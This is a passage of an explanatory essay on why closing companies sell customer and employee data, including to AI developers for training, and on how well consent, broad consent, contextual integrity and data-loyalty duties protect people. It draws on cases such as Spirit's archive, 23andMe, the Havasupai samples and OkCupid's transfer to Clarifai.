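where v is what the data is worth to the buyer and h is the harm to data subjects. The price does not matter here because it only moves money from the buyer to the seller. The model leaves out F and P for a similar reason, since a customer who leaves will usually spend the money elsewhere and a fine goes to someone else.

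In a hypothetical example, a company that expects to stay in business might lose $5 in future sales for each person whose data it sells, while a company that is closing might lose only 10 cents.

| Holder | Harm (h) | Holder's profit from selling | Does it sell? | Society's gain from a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going concern, F = 5 | 4 | −3.5 | No | −1.2 |
| Closing firm, F = 0.1 | 4 | 1.4 | Yes | −1.2 |
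| Going concern, F = 5 | 1 | −3.5 | No | 1.8 |
| Closing firm, F = 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 | Yes | 1.8 |

The closing firm sells whether the harm is 4 or 1, because it does not count harm in its decision. Harm affects a holder only if customers leave or a regulator penalizes it. A closing firm has few customers left to lose and may have no money to pay a fine.

A ban on sales by closing firms would prevent the loss of 1.2 when the harm is 4, but it would also prevent the gain of 1.8 when the harm is 1. A flat penalty above 1.7 would also stop both sales. A penalty equal to the harm would stop only the sale with a harm of 4, but a regulator would have to know the harm, and the firm would have to be able to pay.

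Being able to sell the same data more than once can also change a healthy company's decision. If three buyers each pay $2 per person in the dataset, the company earns $6 per person. Its costs may still be only $5.50 per person, because it cleans the data once and can lose an angry customer only once. That would leave a profit of 50 cents per person, although each new copy could add to the harm.

Start-ups that are shutting down fit the model fairly well. Futurism reports that SimpleClosure, the company that helped cielo24 sell its archive, had handled nearly 100 deals for defunct companies in a year and recovered over $1 million, an average of a little over $10,000 a deal. Gizmodo gives top prices of $100,000 in one place and "hundreds of thousands" in another, so headline prices are probably far above what most founders receive. By contrast, Warmly, which was about to join HubSpot, turned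 down up to $300,000. Its chief executive may have had other reasons, but he also had staff and customers who could have objected.

### A promise that becomes worth breaking

A company can attract customers by promising never to sell their data. Taylor uses a model to explain why such a promise can be profitable. In the model, two shops sell different products, and people who would pay a high price for one are more likely to pay a high price for the other. The first shop can sell the second a list of its customers, which the second can use to charge people different prices.

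Suppose two shops sell different products to the same 100 customers. For each product, 50 customers would pay $10 and the rest only $4, and 34 customers would pay $10 for each of the two. The first shop earns the most by charging $10, which brings in $500. Without a list of the first shop's buyers, the second shop also charges $10 and earns $500. With the list, it can charge those buyers $10, which 34 of them accept, and charge everyone else $4, which all 50 accept. It then earns $540, so the list is worth $40 to the second shop.

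This works only if customers do not expect it. Otherwise, some of the 34 will refuse the first product to be listed as non-buyers and get the second product for $4. Taylor's equations imply that about seven people would do this, which is enough to make the list worthless. The first shop's revenue then falls to about $430. It would have earned $500 if it could have made a binding promise not to sell the list.

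Taylor found that firms benefit from selling customer lists when customers do not expect the sale. When customers do expect it, firms are better off being unable to sell. A binding promise not to sell does not always benefit customers, because a shop that can sell its list may lower its price to attract customers who would otherwise refuse to buy.

An AI developer that buys old emails is unlikely to set prices for the people who wrote them, so this mechanism does not apply directly to a sale like Spirit's. More generally, though, a company's reasons for keeping a promise change over time. While the company in the earlier example is healthy, selling to one buyer would bring in $2 per person and cost $5.50, so it loses nothing by keeping its word. If the company fails, breaking the promise earns $1.40 per person, so it may break a promise it meant to keep when customers signed up.

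Economists call this a commitment problem. Customers who understand it will give the promise less weight from the start. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that the company will fail and sell their data, and the sale would do each of them $4 of harm, the expected harm of joining is 80 cents. Even a company that means to keep its promise may therefore lose customers.

Outside certification can make a company's privacy promise somewhat more credible. According to Taylor, TRUSTe, which awarded privacy seals to websites, was the first to tell the FTC that the toy shop Toysmart planned to sell its customer list. Deleting old data is more reliable, because a company cannot sell records it no longer has, but the company also loses any further use of them.

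### When firms share data with each other

Calzolari and Pavan (2004), in *On the Optimality of Privacy in Sequential Contracting*, looked for cases in which a seller does best by promising complete privacy, however much a later seller would pay for its information. They proved that this is so if:

- the first seller has no stake in how much the later one sells
- customers who value one product highly also tend to value the other highly
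- the value of the later product to a customer does not depend on what they bought from the first seller.

Customers who know that a purchase will reveal something about them will buy only if they get a better deal. Under these conditions, that deal costs the first seller more than it can gain by passing on the information.

If any of the conditions is not met, the first seller may prefer to share data even without payment. OkCupid's founders had a stake in Clarifai, so they could gain from a free transfer that did nothing for OkCupid's business. Calzolari and Pavan also assume that the first seller can be trusted to keep its promise. This assumption is least realistic when a company is about to close.

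*Information Revelation and Privacy Protection* (Argenziano and Bonatti, 2020) models a customer who deals with two firms in turn. If no regulation applies and the first firm cannot commit to keeping the customer's data private, it always passes the data to the second. By the time it decides, the customer has already bought, so keeping the data private can no longer influence that purchase. This happens even when the two firms would have earned more in total if the customer had known from the start that they would not share the data.

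The customer can sometimes benefit from the transfer, because the second firm can use the data to choose a product's quality as well as its price. Let b be the value the customer places on an extra unit of quality, and let the terms of a deal be the value of its quality minus its price. In the model, if the second firm learns that a customer would pay $1 more, it changes the terms by

(b² − 1) / (2 − b²) dollars

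If b is 0, the customer's terms get 50 cents worse, because the firm only raises the price. If b is 1, the two effects cancel out. If b is 1.2, the terms improve by about 79 cents. Customers who foresee this may buy less from the first firm to look less keen, or buy more so that the second firm offers them better quality.

In *Data Markets with Privacy-Conscious Consumers* (2023), Argenziano and Bonatti identified conditions under which sharing customer data raises firms' total profits even though customers change what they buy to protect themselves. This helps explain why data markets survive among people who care about privacy. They also found that requiring firms to tell customers about sharing can help or harm those customers. Disclosure lets a firm commit to sharing only when it raises the firms' combined profits, and the customer may prefer a different arrangement. Requiring consent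 always helped customers in the model because either side could then refuse, but it also blocked some sharing that would have produced a net gain.

Spirit's flight attendants had much less room to respond than the customers in these models. Their jobs required them to write messages, and they could not have negotiated compensation for the risk that an AI company would one day buy those messages.

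### What one person's data reveals about another

One person's data can also benefit or harm other people who were not asked, which economists call a data externality. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, explain how such externalities can push the price of data close to zero.

Their example has a platform and two users, here called Ana and Ben. Full information about each user is worth 1 to the platform. Ana values her privacy at 0.5, and Ben values his at more, say 3. If each person's data revealed nothing about the other, Ana would sell and Ben would not, which would be the best outcome.

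Now suppose that the two are so alike that data about either one reveals almost everything about the other. The sale then goes as follows:

1. The platform can offer Ana enough to buy her data, since it is worth more to the platform than her privacy is to her.
2. Ana's data reveals nearly everything about Ben, so he has almost no privacy left to protect and will sell his own data for almost nothing.
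3. Ben's data in turn reveals nearly everything about Ana, so she can no longer get 0.5 and also has to accept almost nothing.

The platform gets information worth 2 and pays close to zero. Ana and Ben lose privacy they value at 3.5 in total, so the sale causes a net loss of 1.5. An observer who saw only the prices might conclude that neither cared about privacy.

The size of the effect depends on the correlation between the two people, ρ (rho). In a simple version of the example, data about Ana removes a share ρ² of the platform's uncertainty about Ben. That share is 25% when ρ is 0.5 and 81% when ρ is 0.9.

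A genetic test also reveals information about the relatives of the person tested. Identical twins have almost the same DNA, so a company learns nearly as much from testing one as from testing both. For a trait that depends on the small effects of many genes, the genetic correlation between full siblings is about 0.5, so testing one sibling removes roughly a quarter of the uncertainty about the other's inherited tendency. Testing both parents removes about half. The 1.9 million people who deleted their 23andMe accounts could not delete what could be inferred about them from their relatives' records.

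Email can be even more revealing, because it often contains another person's words. If Ana sells a thread in which Ben describes his divorce, the buyer can read about it directly instead of inferring it. Ben can protect the thread only if everyone who received it also refuses to sell. People are sometimes careless with other people's information. Jones and Tonetti cite an experiment in which most of the MIT students surveyed were willing to give up three close friends' email addresses for a free pizza.

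An employer that sells its whole archive does not need to buy from Ana or Ben. Their example still matters for the sale model because h must include harm to people the holder never dealt with, such as a patient or an employee's former spouse. These people were never customers, so they have no business to withdraw, and the harm to them hardly affects F.

The data one person sells can also describe other people. Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between platforms does not solve this problem and can make it worse. The losses are greatest when people who care little about privacy sell data that describes people who care a lot. Under some conditions, shutting down the market would make people better off. A tax set separately for each person could in theory produce the best outcome, but would be impractical.

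They also propose that an intermediary remove whatever Ana's data reveals about Ben before the platform receives it. Ordinary de-identification instead hides that the data is about Ana. This is easier to do with numbers than with a conversation. Removing Ben from an email thread would mean deleting his messages and much of what Ana wrote in reply, so the thread would no longer be a good example of how two people solved a problem.

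### The case for wider reuse

Jones and Tonetti emphasise the opposite danger, that companies will share too little data. In one of their examples, hospitals train software to recognise skin cancer from images. If each hospital uses only its own patients' images, every program learns from a small sample. If every developer could use all the images, doctors everywhere would have better software, and no hospital would have fewer images than before.

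A hospital may still refuse to sell if the buyer could use the images to take its business. Economists call the replacement of existing firms by better ones creative destruction. It can benefit the public, but the firm at risk has a strong reason not to sell its data.

Jones and Tonetti compared several rules in a model of a whole economy. They measured welfare under each rule by how much everyone's consumption would have to fall from the best possible outcome to leave people only as well off as they are under that rule.

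| Rule | Share of each firm's data that other firms use | Welfare, with the best outcome as 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 56% | 100 |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 99.5 |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 92.5 |
| Selling data is illegal | 0% | 39.6 |

Firms that own the data use all of it themselves, which is more than consumers would like, but sell little to others. Consumers who own the data weigh their privacy against the payment, without worrying about creative destruction, and sell to many firms. In their plain-language account of this work, Jones and Tonetti argue that people now get Gmail and Tesla cars partly in exchange for giving each company exclusive rights to their data, and that this exclusivity holds back competition and innovation.

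Jones and Tonetti say that their numbers are illustrations and should not be compared directly with facts about the American economy, so the figure of 39.6 does not estimate the effect of any real law against data sales. They assume that every firm's data is equally useful to every other firm, although a bakery would learn little from Spirit's crew rosters. They base the importance of data on what they call a "casual guess" about its share of the economy. The ban they model also covers all data sales, while the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2026 covered only sensitive data.

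Jones and Tonetti give privacy considerable weight. In their main example, having all of their data shared with every firm is as bad for consumers as losing 10% of their consumption. But the model leaves out insurers that use data to refuse customers and shops that use it to raise prices. Each consumer in the model also weighs only their own privacy, so the result that consumer ownership is nearly ideal doesn't cover cases like Ana and Ben's. In the version published in 2020, they still conclude that consumer ownership can come close to the best outcome.

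The CGO, an American policy research centre, objects that this conclusion depends on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. The objection has some merit, since data can be nonrival in use and still lose commercial value when competitors obtain it. But that possibility does not defeat their argument, because a hospital would keep the images to itself for fear of losing its advantage.

According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and at no cost will reach the same efficient outcome whoever owns the data at first. Jones and Tonetti assume that such bargaining fails, partly because a consumer cannot credibly promise to sell to only one firm. They add that real firms often show "a remarkable inability to avoid selling or using data", even after promising otherwise. Bargaining would also be hard in a sale like Spirit's, where Google would have had to find and negotiate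 with tens of thousands of current and former workers.

Some argue that firms sell too little data, and others that they sell too much. These views are easier to reconcile if the losses a firm risks by selling include business lost to competitors as well as customers who leave in protest. A financially healthy hospital may refuse a sale that would save lives because it fears helping its competitors. A failed hospital no longer has that fear, so it will sell its images to whoever pays more, whether that is a cancer researcher or a company that would use them against patients. Closing firms therefore release data that healthy firms would keep, for harmful uses as well as good ones.

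Earlier attempts to pay people directly for their data had little success, according to Axios. Verb, the app that lets people set a price for records of their phone activity, expects AI laboratories to be its biggest buyers. But a single person's shopping history is worth little to a laboratory, and buying from a million people separately is more work than buying one archive from a company.

### What a record sells for

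Reported deals give some idea of r, the price per person, but only a rough one.

| Deal | Price | Divided by | Price per unit | What else affected the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit's archive | $10 million | 175,658 employee records | About $57 | It also covered messages, source code and operating records |
| Spirit's archive | $10 million | 600 million emails and Teams messages | Under 2 cents | It also covered employee records, source code and operating records |
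| 23andMe | $305 million | 13 to 15 million customers | About $20 to $23 | The buyer got a running business and its brand |
| RadioShack | $26.2 million | 117 million customers | About 22 cents | The buyer got the brand but only part of the customer data |
| Mailing lists in the early 2000s | $150 | 1,000 names | 15 cents | The broker could sell the same names again |

The figure for 23andMe is a range because sources usually cited roughly 15 million customers before the bankruptcy, while its founder mentioned 13 million users afterwards.

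The two results for Spirit use the same $10 million, so they can't be added together as separate prices. GW Media Relations' *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) also lists marketing and project-management data in the sale. Dividing the price by the archive's 30 million lines of code gives 33 cents a line, which is as valid as the other two results but no more helpful. Nobody outside Google knows how it would have split its bid among these types of data.

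An average also does not show what one more record is worth. Some mailboxes must be worth far more than others. A crew scheduler's messages from a week of storms could provide many training tasks, while a new employee's might contain little except welcome emails.

Auction prices also depend on the competition. Google only had to outbid Mercor, so the archive may have been worth much more to Google than $10 million. The price of 23andMe rose in a month from an opening bid of about $3.50 per customer to about $20, although its DNA data was the same. The co-founder behind the winning bid may also have wanted the business for reasons other than profit.

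None of these prices measures harm to the data subject. Taylor cites a 2002 study that put the value of protection against errors, improper access and secondary use at between $30.49 and $44.62 per person. That is more than the buyer of 23andMe paid per customer, but it may not reflect what those customers had to lose, because the study concerned ordinary websites and people value privacy very differently depending on how researchers ask. The students who gave up their friends' addresses for a pizza would suggest a much lower figure.

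### How much purchased data improves a model

The benefit to society also depends on v, the data's value to the buyer. According to Smalley, experts expect Spirit's messages to be useful for training agents to do professional work. Nobody outside the AI companies can say how useful, because no tests of such archives have been published.

The older evidence suggests that more data helps, but by less and less. Jones and Tonetti used results from Google and Facebook researchers, published between 2015 and 2017, on image-recognition software trained with different numbers of pictures. The error rate roughly followed this rule:

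error rate = constant × (number of images)^−β

Their estimates of β ranged from 0.033 to 0.143, with an average of 0.082. At that average, doubling the number of images reduces errors by a little under 6%, and halving the errors would take about 4,700 times as many images. These figures are too old and too specific to predict how much Spirit's messages will help an AI agent. A developer with few examples of airline work might gain much more than this rule would predict from its first archive, and much less from its tenth.

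The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2018 study of Amazon's sales forecasts, which became more accurate with more weeks of data about a product. Adding more products in the same category did little to improve the forecasts. If the same is true of workplace data, a long record of one airline's decisions might be more useful than short records from many companies.

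Stricter de-identification may lower the data's value to a buyer. Google accepted the unions' safeguards without reducing its price, so it evidently did not expect them to ruin the data. But $10 million is a small amount for Google, which may have bought the archive partly to find out whether data like this is worth buying.

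## What consent can cover when the buyer is unknown

People who join a dating site usually can't foresee that their data will be resold, though economists' models of data sales often assume that customers can. To consent, a person needs at least a rough idea of what they are permitting. But when a company collects data, neither the company nor the person may know who will have it in ten years, or what they will be able to do with it.

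Clearer privacy policies do not solve this problem, because even an honest company cannot disclose what it does not yet know. *Big Data Destroyer of Informed Consent* (2018) makes this point about medical records. When researchers analyse the records with machine learning, neither they nor the patients can know in advance what the analysis will find, or how well any attempt to anonymise the records will work.

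A person may know either the buyer or the use of their data without knowing the other. The voice actor Greg Marston knew that IBM had his recordings, but not that it would clone his voice. 23andMe customers who agreed to medical research knew roughly what researchers would do with their DNA, but not that a different organisation would one day own it.

In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) borrows the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's phrase "moral magic" to describe how consent can turn a trespass into a dinner party. But a person who consents to one company collecting their data has not consented to its use by an unknown buyer, just as a host who invites one guest has not invited whoever buys the invitation from that guest.

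### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai, a Native American tribe of about 650 people, live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into what seemed to be an epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, for what he called a "diabetes-centered project".

According to the Arizona Court of Appeals in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the Havasupai would probably not be interested, but almost immediately Markow prepared a successful grant application to study schizophrenia among them. The court took most of these facts from an investigation commissioned by the university's governing board, and at that stage of the case it had to read them in the tribe's favour. Markow has denied wrongdoing.

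Between 1990 and 1992 the researchers took blood from more than 200 people, according to the court. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* gives a figure of about 400, collected up to 1994. The team soon concluded that genes did not explain the diabetes, but the university kept the samples. Researchers there and elsewhere then used them to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia to North America. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai belief that their people originated in the canyon.

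The donors had signed a form that allowed researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Markow said she had kept it simple because English was a second language for many Havasupai and few had graduated from high school, according to New York Times extracts in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010). She said students had also explained the project aloud and donors could ask questions. The donors believed they "might get a cure" for diabetes, according to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*.

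| Research | Do the form's words cover it? | Did the donors expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Yes | Yes |
| Schizophrenia | Probably, as a behavioural or medical disorder | No |
| Inbreeding | Perhaps, if it helped to explain a disorder | No |
| Ancient migration | No | No |

Only the migration research fits the usual case of an unforeseen use. A graduate student took it up years later, using technology that could find differences in the Havasupai's DNA. By the court's account, though, Markow had schizophrenia in mind from the start, so the researchers could have named schizophrenia on the consent form. A short, general phrase was easier for donors to read but gave them less idea of what they were permitting.

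Carletta Tilousi, a member of the Havasupai tribe, learned of the wider research at a student's dissertation defence in March 2003. That May the tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation. The tribe and 52 of its members then sued. A federal judge dismissed the individuals' claims of lack of informed consent and breach of fiduciary duty, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009). A state judge dismissed the remaining claims because of defects in the plaintiffs' demand letters, but the appeals court reversed that decision in 2008.

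In April 2010 the university agreed to return the samples and pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members, about $17,000 each. Mello and Wolf (2010) observed in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent for storing samples and using them in unrelated studies.

### What people understand when they agree

Most people who agree to a privacy policy have only the text, whereas the Havasupai had someone to explain the form. In 2015 The New York Times checked the 100 most popular American websites and found that 85 of the 99 with English-language terms reserved the right to transfer users' information in a merger, bankruptcy or similar deal.

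Few people read far enough to find such a clause. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 university students sign up for an invented social network. 74% skipped the privacy policy, and the others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. Nearly all the students missed terms that let the site share their data with employers and take their first-born child as payment.

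Many people also misunderstand what having a privacy policy means. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey that Solove cites, 52% wrongly believed that it meant the company kept users' information confidential. That belief gives them a reason not to expect a sale, even when the policy permits one. Simpler wording may not help much. A team led by the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar showed people privacy notices of varying simplicity and found that the differences had essentially no effect on what they understood or were willing to disclose. Even Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, calls his own privacy decisions a "wild guess".

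Some people would refuse consent if they knew a company would benefit. Caulfield and Murdoch (2017), in *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, report a study in which 68% of people were willing to give unrestricted consent to research on their samples. That share fell to 55% if companies might use the samples to develop patents and earn profits. In another survey, of 1,201 people in Alberta, Canada, 45.1% had a "great deal" of trust in researchers with university funding, 19.5% in university researchers with industry funding, and 6% in industry's own research.

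The first result shows that a profit motive deters some people, but most who would have agreed still would. Both surveys asked about hypothetical choices or general trust, and people may act differently when a real company has their data.

Most evidence of how people respond to a transfer comes from those who learned of it in the news or through a direct notice. About 15% of 23andMe's customers deleted their accounts after the bankruptcy filing, and more than an eighth of the people Bisnode emailed in Poland objected to its use of their data. More than a million people in England opted out of NHS data sharing in June 2021, after publicity about a plan to share family doctors' records more widely. Lawyers for the Havasupai plaintiffs wrote that many had become afraid to visit the clinic or give blood for their own treatment. Stanford Law School's *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About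 Consent* adds that the case led other tribes to refuse to take part in research.

These were not controlled experiments, and official warnings also prompted the deletions at 23andMe. More direct evidence comes from a user study led by Nathan Good, which Solove cites. It found that people often regretted accepting online terms once they learned what was in them.

There is less evidence about AI training. In a 2023 Pew survey, 81% of Americans who had heard of AI expected companies using it to handle personal information in ways people would not be comfortable with. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,514 Reddit discussions from 14 medical communities. About 13% were mainly about how developers train and test models, and only about 0.5% were about sharing data with third parties. This doesn't mean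 that people accept such sharing, since they can hardly discuss a recipient they have never heard of, and people who post in medical forums may differ from other patients.

### Asking again for each use

If consent covers only what a person knew about, each new use needs new consent. Medical researchers traditionally followed this rule by asking volunteers before each study. It would have required the researchers who used the Havasupai samples to return to the donors before studying schizophrenia and again before studying migration.

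Caulfield and Murdoch argue that biobanks, which store tissue and health data for research, often use forms of consent that do not meet legal requirements. Samples can be lost as a result. In 2010 Texas had to destroy more than five million blood samples from newborn babies after five parents sued because nobody had asked for their consent.

Asking for consent every time also has drawbacks. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, note that researchers may use a biobank's samples in dozens or hundreds of new projects a year, over decades. People tire of the requests and stop answering, or agree without thinking. Those who still answer may differ from the rest, which can bias the results.

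Suppose a hospital emails 10,000 former patients to ask whether it can use their records in a new study. If 3,000 reply and 2,400 of them agree, the hospital can use 24% of the records, although only 6% of the patients refused. The other 70%, who didn't reply, might have agreed or might never have seen the email.

Caulfield and Murdoch reply that online tools now make it easy to ask people for consent. But each request takes someone time to consider, and a company that can send requests easily may send many. Europe's cookie banners are an example. Solove thinks people mostly click "accept" to make the banner go away, and that this recorded consent may embolden companies to do more with the data.

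Bias also matters less to some buyers than to medical researchers. A developer who wants examples of how airline staff handled a storm can do without the schedulers who refuse, as long as enough others agree. But an email thread needs the agreement of everyone in it, so one refusal could remove a whole conversation.

### Broad consent with safeguards

Under broad consent, a person agrees once to a range of future uses, subject to stated safeguards, and isn't told about each use or user. It is narrower than blanket consent, which has no restrictions. *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples* explains that American federal research rules have allowed broad consent since January 2019 for storing and reusing identifiable information and samples. It gives review by an independent ethics committee as an example of the conditions attached to broad consent.

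Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that consent to future, unspecified studies can inform donors better than it might seem. Consent is meant to tell people about the relevant risks and let them refuse. In a drug trial, the main risks are physical and depend on the particular study. Once a biobank has someone's blood, the main risks are that private information will leak or that researchers will do something the donor objects to. These risks depend mostly on how the biobank is run, so a donor who knows its rules knows the most important facts before any study is planned.

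Opponents of broad consent answer that a donor cannot weigh the risks of a study nobody has thought of. In a representative American survey that Caulfield and Murdoch cite, nearly 44% found blanket consent unacceptable and 38% thought it the worst of the options. The survey is weaker evidence against broad consent, which has safeguards that blanket consent lacks. But Mikkelsen and colleagues accept that ordinary broad consent does too little to protect donors' values over time, so they want "deep" broad consent, with strong ethical review and continuing communication. If the Havasupai had received regular news of the research, they could have objected to the migration study before publication.

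Tiered consent and meta-consent also make broad consent more selective. Tiered consent lets a donor rule out categories such as private research. Meta-consent lets a donor accept all publicly funded health research, for example, but ask to hear about each study with a military application. Mikkelsen and colleagues doubt that research falls neatly into such categories. Shops and armies can use the same face-recognition model, so a person who ruled out military use might have to rule out the whole model.

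The argument for broad consent becomes much weaker when a company sells its data. A donor relies on one organisation's committee, security and rules, and a sale can replace all three. Broad consent can reasonably still apply after a sale only if the buyer has to keep these safeguards. TTAM, which bought 23andMe, promised to keep many of them, but a typical business-transfer clause requires none, so agreeing to one is much closer to giving blanket consent.

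A company that does not know who will buy its data can still disclose that it may sell it. *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization of biobanks* notes that many guidelines call for telling research participants about possible commercial uses, partly because this affects their willingness to take part. A dating site could likewise tell new members that it might sell their photos to software companies. Some would then join a different site, which is a reason to require the disclosure and explains why companies avoid it.

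### Judging the transfer by its setting

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which it occurs (summarised in Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*). Applying the theory does not depend on predicting the buyer. Five features describe a flow, and four of them changed when OkCupid gave its users' photos to Clarifai.

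| Feature | On the dating site | In the handover to Clarifai |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user | OkCupid |
| Recipient | People looking for a partner | A face-recognition company |
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Type of information | One profile at a time | Nearly three million photos, with demographic and location data |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which information passes) | The user chooses to show it | The site gives it away without telling the user |

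Under this test, making a photo visible to strangers who want a date does not make every other flow of that photo appropriate, so Match's argument that users knew their profiles were public fails.

People's judgements seem to work somewhat like this. In *Measuring Privacy* (2016), Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum asked people to rate short descriptions of data use. The ratings depended heavily on who received the information and what they did with it, even for information people usually call sensitive.

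People in the same setting can disagree about its norms. One Flickr photographer whose pictures went into MegaFace was angry, while another thought people should expect such use. The Havasupai case involved two communities with different norms. Geneticists commonly shared stored samples, and the main American funder of medical research required some of its grantees to deposit genetic data in a shared database. Someone who judged the case only by researchers' customs would have found little wrong, but for the Havasupai, blood has a spiritual significance.

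Norms can also change for the worse. If every dating site sold its photos, people might come to expect it, and the sales would then seem appropriate. Nissenbaum replies that custom is only the starting point. A data flow that breaks with custom is presumed wrong unless its defenders show that it better serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting. Critics can use the same standard to challenge an accepted custom. Dating sites exist to help people find partners, and selling face recognition to police forces does not serve that purpose.

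This gives a regulator a reasonable question to ask about a sale, and the European compatibility test and California's rule on reasonable expectations already involve a similar question. It is less helpful to a person whose values differ from most people's, since that person may want a veto rather than a judgement about what is normal.

### Putting duties on the holder

*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) argues that consent would fail even if everyone read and understood every notice, because companies can use data from people who agree to infer things about people who refuse. The paper contrasts privacy with medicine, where patients sign a consent form only after experts have judged that the risks are worth taking. In privacy, consent has often been the only check, so a click can permit almost any practice.

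Solove argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people cannot weigh the harms of sharing data unless they understand how others might later use it. But a law that made every decision for them would take away the freedom to choose, including from people who are happy to trade their data for a discount.

His 2024 article proposes a compromise that he calls "murky consent". People could still agree, but their agreement would give the company only a weak and limited licence, subject to four duties:

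- to obtain consent in a way that suits the risk, without manipulation
- to avoid uses that people would not reasonably expect
- to put people's interests before the company's own
- to avoid unreasonable risks to individuals or society.

Solove applies the second duty to AI. Under many privacy laws, a company can train AI on its users' data by adding a sentence to its privacy notice. Under his proposal, that sentence would have no effect if people did not reasonably expect the training.

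Solove answers the objection that this is paternalistic by arguing that the law already limits what people can agree to. Someone may choose to eat unhealthy food, but a supermarket may not sell them tainted food, even if they consent. This reply works well for clear dangers but is less helpful for an email archive, where a person might reasonably take a small risk for money and a regulator would have to decide how much risk to allow.

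The third duty has the most detailed legal proposal. *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023) contains a model state law that would forbid companies to act against the best interests of people who trust them with their data. More specific rules, such as limits on what a company may collect, would supplement this general duty. Richards later served as the ombudsman in the 23andMe bankruptcy. In an earlier summary by Oxford Faculty of Law (2020), he and Hartzog limited the duty to what people have exposed to the company, so a dating site would not have to look after its members' interests in general.

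OkCupid's transfer would probably have violated this duty, because it could benefit the founders but did nothing for members. Unlike in the FTC's case, a more permissive privacy policy would not have been a defence.

*Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* reports that critics call the duty vague, doubt that it can work for companies with millions of users, and see a conflict with corporate law, under which directors already have duties to the company and its shareholders. The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* reports Richards and Hartzog's reply that a company would have to consider the interests of a reasonable user, not each individual user. This standard makes the duty workable, but could overlook an unusual objection like the Havasupai's.

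Another criticism is that violations of a duty of loyalty would be hard to detect. OkCupid's transfer stayed secret for almost five years, and such a duty would not have revealed it any sooner. Susser's *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (2019) partly answers this by proposing that the law keep requiring notices even if it stops treating silence as consent. A notice can help even if few people read it, as the court filing about Spirit's auction did.

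A duty of loyalty is harder to apply to bankruptcy and resale. The managers of an insolvent company have to raise money for its creditors, so the duty would protect customers only if the law ranked it above that obligation or restricted the sale directly. The duty also arises from trust between a person and a company. OkCupid's users had never dealt with Clarifai, so a loyalty law would have to make OkCupid bind Clarifai to the same duty, or impose it on Clarifai directly.

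### What would have helped OkCupid's users

OkCupid broke its promise to users and could have ignored any other rule too, so the alternatives are easier to compare if we assume it had complied with them.

With **fresh consent**, OkCupid would have emailed its users in September 2014 to say that Clarifai wanted their photos for image recognition, and would have sent only the photos of those who agreed. Users would have known the buyer because OkCupid would have asked them at the time of the transfer instead of when they joined. Clarifai would have lost the most, since it would probably have received far fewer than three million photos, while OkCupid would have risked annoying its users with another email. But Clarifai could not have named all its future customers in 2014, so users would still have agreed without knowing whether a foreign military would one day use the software.

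**Dynamic consent** lets people use a website to see what researchers are doing with their data and to change their choices at any time. OkCupid's users could have followed Clarifai's work and withdrawn when it began selling face recognition. Withdrawal would have kept their photos out of later training but would not have changed models that Clarifai had already finished. OkCupid or Clarifai would also have had to pay for the website for as long as Clarifai had the photos. Many users would have stopped checking it, especially since people tend to leave a dating site once they find a partner.

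*Property, Privacy, and Personal Data* (2004), by the American law professor Paul Schwartz, proposes attaching limits to personal data that would bind anyone who later obtains it, much as a right of way across a field binds whoever buys the field. A person could permit one category of use, and any further use or transfer would need their agreement. Under such a rule, OkCupid's users could have enforced the limits against Clarifai without having a contract with it. Voice actors also have no contract with the buyer when a speech company resells their recordings.

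Buyers would bear much of the cost, because they would have to check where data came from and what limits applied to its use. They would probably pay sellers less as a result. Photos have no public register where a buyer can look up those limits, as a buyer of land can look up a right of way, and anyone can copy a file without its terms.

Software could keep some limits attached to the data. Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes that pass a person's privacy preferences between AI agents, for example from a travel agent to a hotel's booking agent. They say two earlier systems for sending privacy preferences to websites, P3P and Do Not Track, failed because they had no legal force and companies largely ignored them. Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that California requires businesses to respect, has done better because regulators enforce it. None of these signals would automatically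 pass from a photo to a model trained on it, so the law would have to specify whether the limits cover models.

OkCupid could have kept the photos on its own computers and let Clarifai run its training software there. Researchers in England use a comparable system, OpenSAFELY, to study patients' records. It runs their programs where the records are stored and gives them only results that staff have checked. With this arrangement, Clarifai would have had no copy of the photos to lose or resell, and OkCupid could have ended Clarifai's access at any time.

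Clarifai would most likely have had to pay for the computers and staff. It would also have had to run its software on another company's machines, which might have exposed trade secrets. This option suits a medical researcher who wants a table of averages better than an AI developer who wants to take away a model, because nobody can check a model's millions of numbers by eye for traces of a face. A facility also doesn't control what the model is used for, so without a separate rule on purposes, Clarifai could still have sold the finished model to an army.

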